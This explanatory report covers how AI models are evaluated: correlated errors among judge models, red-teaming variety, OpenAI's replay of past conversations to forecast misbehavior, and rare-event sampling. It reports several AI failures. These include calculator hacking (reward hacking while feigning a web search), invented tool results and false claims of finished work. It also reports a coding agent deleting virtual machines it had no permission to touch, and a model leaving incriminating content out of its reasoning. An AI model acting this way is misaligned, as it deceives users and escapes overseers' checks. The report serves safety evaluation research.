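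Models that write alike don't necessarily make similar mistakes, and it is the mistakes that matter for judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They then had nine judges grade 39 models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

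Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike across 130 models as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training may contribute to it, but that analysis was preliminary and only correlational.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the share that both miss:

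p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For 1,000 harmful answers, the first judge misses 100, and the second leaves the following number undetected:

| Correlation between errors | Missed by both judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.36, the second judge still catches more than half of what the first one missed. But an evaluator who assumed the judges were independent would expect 10 missed answers when there were 42.

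The two middle correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on models' internal features to tell true claims from false ones. The average was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families did not consistently reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second judge can help more than choosing a more different one. In the example, a second judge that misses only 5% of harmful answers would leave 29 undetected even at a correlation of 0.36, fewer than a judge from another family would.

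Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test was difficult, since people disagreed a lot on a third of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that another panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

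A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, but it's a mistake to treat each additional vote as new evidence. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations that were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. Kohli's panel roughly matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on two others.

### Whether variety has changed a verdict

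The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a red team's makeup, its instructions and the number of rounds can significantly influence what it finds. It is therefore plausible that a more varied tester would sometimes fail a model that a repetitive one had passed, but there is little direct evidence for this.

The closest comparison is in *Rainbow Teaming*. Samvelyan and colleagues tried to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviors from Llama 2-chat 7B, using their own method and an earlier one called PAIR, with the same model writing the prompts:

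| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording between prompts (lower is more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Behaviors elicited, according to Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Behaviors elicited, according to the benchmark's classifier | 1 | 7 |

The more varied method found more failures by either count, but the methods also differ in other ways, so variety may not be the reason. Changing the judge affected the result about as much as changing the tester.

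Their other results show the value of repeating the search on the model being tested. They fine-tuned the same model to refuse prompts from 12 archives, and its failure rate on 300 prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A developer could have stopped testing there, but when the search was rerun against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. Prompts from a search against a different model can also mislead. Those found against Mistral 7B worked on the original Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, while those found against it directly worked 95% of the time. In both cases, the failure rate was higher because the search adapted to the model under test, not because the tester was more varied.

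A convincing experiment would compare two testers that have the same budget and judge and differ only in how varied their tests are. It would run both on several models and have people check the failures they found. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, an evaluator whose tester stops finding new failures can at least restart it from an untrained copy and see whether the new run finds the same ones.

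## OpenAI's replay of past conversations to predict misbehavior before release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how often ordinary users will run into a failure, which a red team's success rate doesn't measure. It replays conversations people have already had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and has graders count how many of the replies are bad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened after release.

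### How the replay works

The method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have a grading model check each reply for every known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
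5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. They excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The graders looked for 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

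The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test, because the researchers registered them before looking at the results. They registered one set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set about six weeks later. Their main analysis used the second set, which they registered after the release but still without having seen the results.

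### How accurate the forecasts were

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The results for GPT-5.4 include both good and bad forecasts:

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
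|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer could also forecast without simulation by assuming that each behavior's rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The researchers' main hypothesis was that simulation would beat this rule, but the results did not support it. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It did well where rates changed a lot, beating the rule on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

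That is encouraging, since large changes matter most, but before release a developer knows only which forecasts differ from the old rate, not which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction, and three moved the other way.

Comparing two simulations works better than comparing a simulation with a real rate, because the two simulations share some errors. With this method, the researchers correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes across all three releases. In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, OpenAI used this kind of comparison to forecast that the model would make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than GPT-5.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had since changed too much.

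All of these accuracy figures compare a grader's labels on simulated replies with the same grader's labels on real ones. If the grader misses some kind of bad reply, the predicted and actual rates will both be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Representative and adversarial prompts

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of prompts from real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used it as a second comparison for the disallowed-content categories it covers. Of 13 large changes in those categories, simulation predicted the direction of 12 and Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of 7.

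Three of the misses were for extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without these three cases, simulation scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. Simulation also gave better estimates of the actual rates for six of nine categories. In the blind analysis, its average score was better by a margin that chance alone would match only 0.6% of the time. That figure rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look less accurate. They made the correction after seeing the results, so they don't treat the final comparison as confirmed.

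Adversarially chosen prompts can mislead because developers pick ones that older models failed on. A new model may improve on those prompts and still fail elsewhere. GPT-5.4 failed none of these prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use its rate of bad replies on that subject was 11.4 per 100,000, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. For violent crime, the failure rate on these prompts rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

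A random sample of conversations avoids this bias. It also looks like ordinary use to the model, which matters if models behave differently when they recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all of the traditional evaluations as tests.

A random sample of past conversations contains few with people in crisis or determined attackers. Tests built from hard cases can include hundreds of such conversations, so they are better when a single failure could be very harmful. But their failure rates can't be taken as the rates in ordinary use, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns.

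### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 misbehaved in a new way that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. It was the most common misaligned behavior in GPT-5.1, and the only significant new one that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

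The replay caught calculator hacking only after GPT-5.1's release, when the researchers simulated that release using conversations with GPT-5 and their automated search found the behavior. OpenAI writes that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but elsewhere both OpenAI and the paper make clear that it *would have* done so.

The result still shows why it helps to regenerate the replies instead of just studying old ones. The behavior came from the new model, so searching GPT-5's own replies would not have revealed it, and tests for known problems would have caught it only if one happened to cover it. But the result is limited evidence that searching regenerated replies can find new problems, because it involves a single, fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew existed.

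The search of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers had calculated in advance what such a result would rule out, assuming that the search would detect any behavior that appeared at least ten times. A behavior with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption is right, the result rules out new behaviors more common than 1 in 35,000. The researchers' only direct evidence for this assumption was the calculator case.

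Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real one was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer would have concluded that the problem was going away when it was about to triple. If the simulation used all 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast came from three or four cases. But chance can't explain the error, because at the real rate there would have been about 70.

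To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations now matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from how they ran the simulation. Most of the large errors, including this one, came from the simulation. Without them, the largest error for any behavior would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. In the simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw no calculator hacking, but the median error from the simulation itself was still a factor of 1.5.

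### Dependence on earlier users

The replay can test a new model only on conversations that people had with an old one. Users may ask for different things once a model can do more or has new tools. This mattered little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which people used in similar ways. The researchers warn that the result might not hold after a big change in what a model can do.

The researchers also tried much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of users' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time. That is only somewhat better than chance, but outside evaluators can use WildChat to make rough forecasts without access to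 a company's data.

Each replay also stops after one reply. If a new model would lead a user astray over twenty messages, the replay would test only one of them, and the old model would have written the earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying the work of a coding agent is harder than replaying a conversation. An agent may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and by the time of the replay those files and computers have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

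OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. A third model, the judge, saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original task record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With this help, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a newer model as the judge, the rate was 42%.

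A realistic-looking simulation could still give the wrong rates of misbehavior, so the researchers also checked the rates. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates were close to the real ones. A later release, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides some further support. Simulations suggested that it would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size in its employees' real use. In one case, the agent could not find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it deleted work on three others.

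In a September 2026 simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's graders have often relied on that reasoning to recognize misbehavior, so part of the drop could be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect.

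### RareTrap and sequential Monte Carlo

OpenAI estimates that replays provide little information about behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure at that rate would still occur about five times a day.

Eshra and colleagues built a method called RareTrap to find rarer model behavior. To make each prompt, they draw 200 random numbers from a bell curve and convert them into a string of 40 tokens, using a small language model's numerical representations of tokens. The result is usually gibberish in a mixture of scripts. They then measure how long and how repetitive the target model's reply is.

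Sequential Monte Carlo reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often replies run to 20,000 tokens, RareTrap does the following:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and measure the replies.
2. Set a threshold that 10% of the replies reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind each kept prompt, and reject any change that takes the reply below the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again, all with replies above it.
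4. Raise the threshold to the level that 10% of these replies reach, and repeat. Stop when at least 10% reach the target length.

The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort:

| Level | Reply length, in tokens | Share of the previous level's replies | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 or more | 10% | 10% |
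| 2 | 1,719 or more | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 8,118 or more | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 or more | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts, with 1,000 for the first level and 900 new ones for each of the next three. With 3,700 ordinary random prompts, the researchers would have expected to see about one such reply, with a 29% chance of seeing none. The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. An event with a probability of one in 10 million would take seven levels and 6,400 prompts.

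The cross-entropy method also keeps the top 10% in each round, but then fits a new distribution to them. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the original distribution and restricts it to prompts above the threshold, which is why the shares can be multiplied. It can still lose variety, since all 1,000 prompts at each level descend from 100. If the method rejects most changes, many prompts will be copies or near-copies, and the estimate will be unreliable. Eshra and colleagues report no estimate for one variation on their main setup, in which the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row. In four other cases, they compared the method with ordinary sampling, and the results agreed. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

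RareTrap's probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and they depend heavily on how the prompts are made. GPT-OSS-20B generated more than 20,000 tokens on 30.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but on only 1.8% of those built from another model's.

The failures it measures waste computation rather than cause harm. In one reply, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly wrote that it was stuck until it reached the length limit. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies were entirely hidden reasoning, so the user would have received nothing.

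Applying the method to harm would take more than a new grader. Length works well because it increases gradually, so the search can rank prompts by how close they come to the target. If a model refuses 99.9% of requests, nearly all the replies get the same score, and the top 10% are no closer to a harmful answer than the rest. Eshra and colleagues note that even ordinary ties in length can bias their estimates. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, study harmful behavior directly by blending a small Qwen model with a less safe version of itself. They need about a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary sampling does. Their method is closer to the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used.

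### Rare replies and rare situations

If selection has made a bad reply rare in every conversation, the chance of seeing it depends on how many conversations are replayed. In the example at the start, the harmful reply's share was one in 120,000 after ten rounds of selection. If every conversation carried that risk, 200,000 replays would have an 81% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. After twenty rounds, when the share was one in 7 billion, the same number of replays would almost certainly produce none.

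Replays also help when a model misbehaves only in certain situations, because nobody has to guess what those situations are. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a prompt like that. Then 200,000 replays would include about 20 of them and produce one or two misaligned answers, even if the developer had never thought to test prompts about fishing. Someone would still have to find those answers among the 200,000. And if users hardly ever write the trigger, such as a request for life advice formatted as a Python string, there may be no such conversation to replay.

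RareTrap can reach prompts that no user has sent, but it explores only the strings that its way of building prompts makes likely. For the open models, it always takes the most likely next token, so each prompt gets one fixed reply. It can therefore find rare prompts that cause a failure, but not a rare bad reply to a common prompt. Finding such a reply requires sampling the same prompt repeatedly. Extreme-value forecasting can then extend the results to a larger number of similar prompts.

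Williams and colleagues suggest extending the replay in a similar way, by sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for that choice. Measuring rare failures in the kinds of conversation people already have would then take fewer replays. The change would not help detect failures that depend on a tool or ability the earlier model lacked, because none of the stored conversations would include it.
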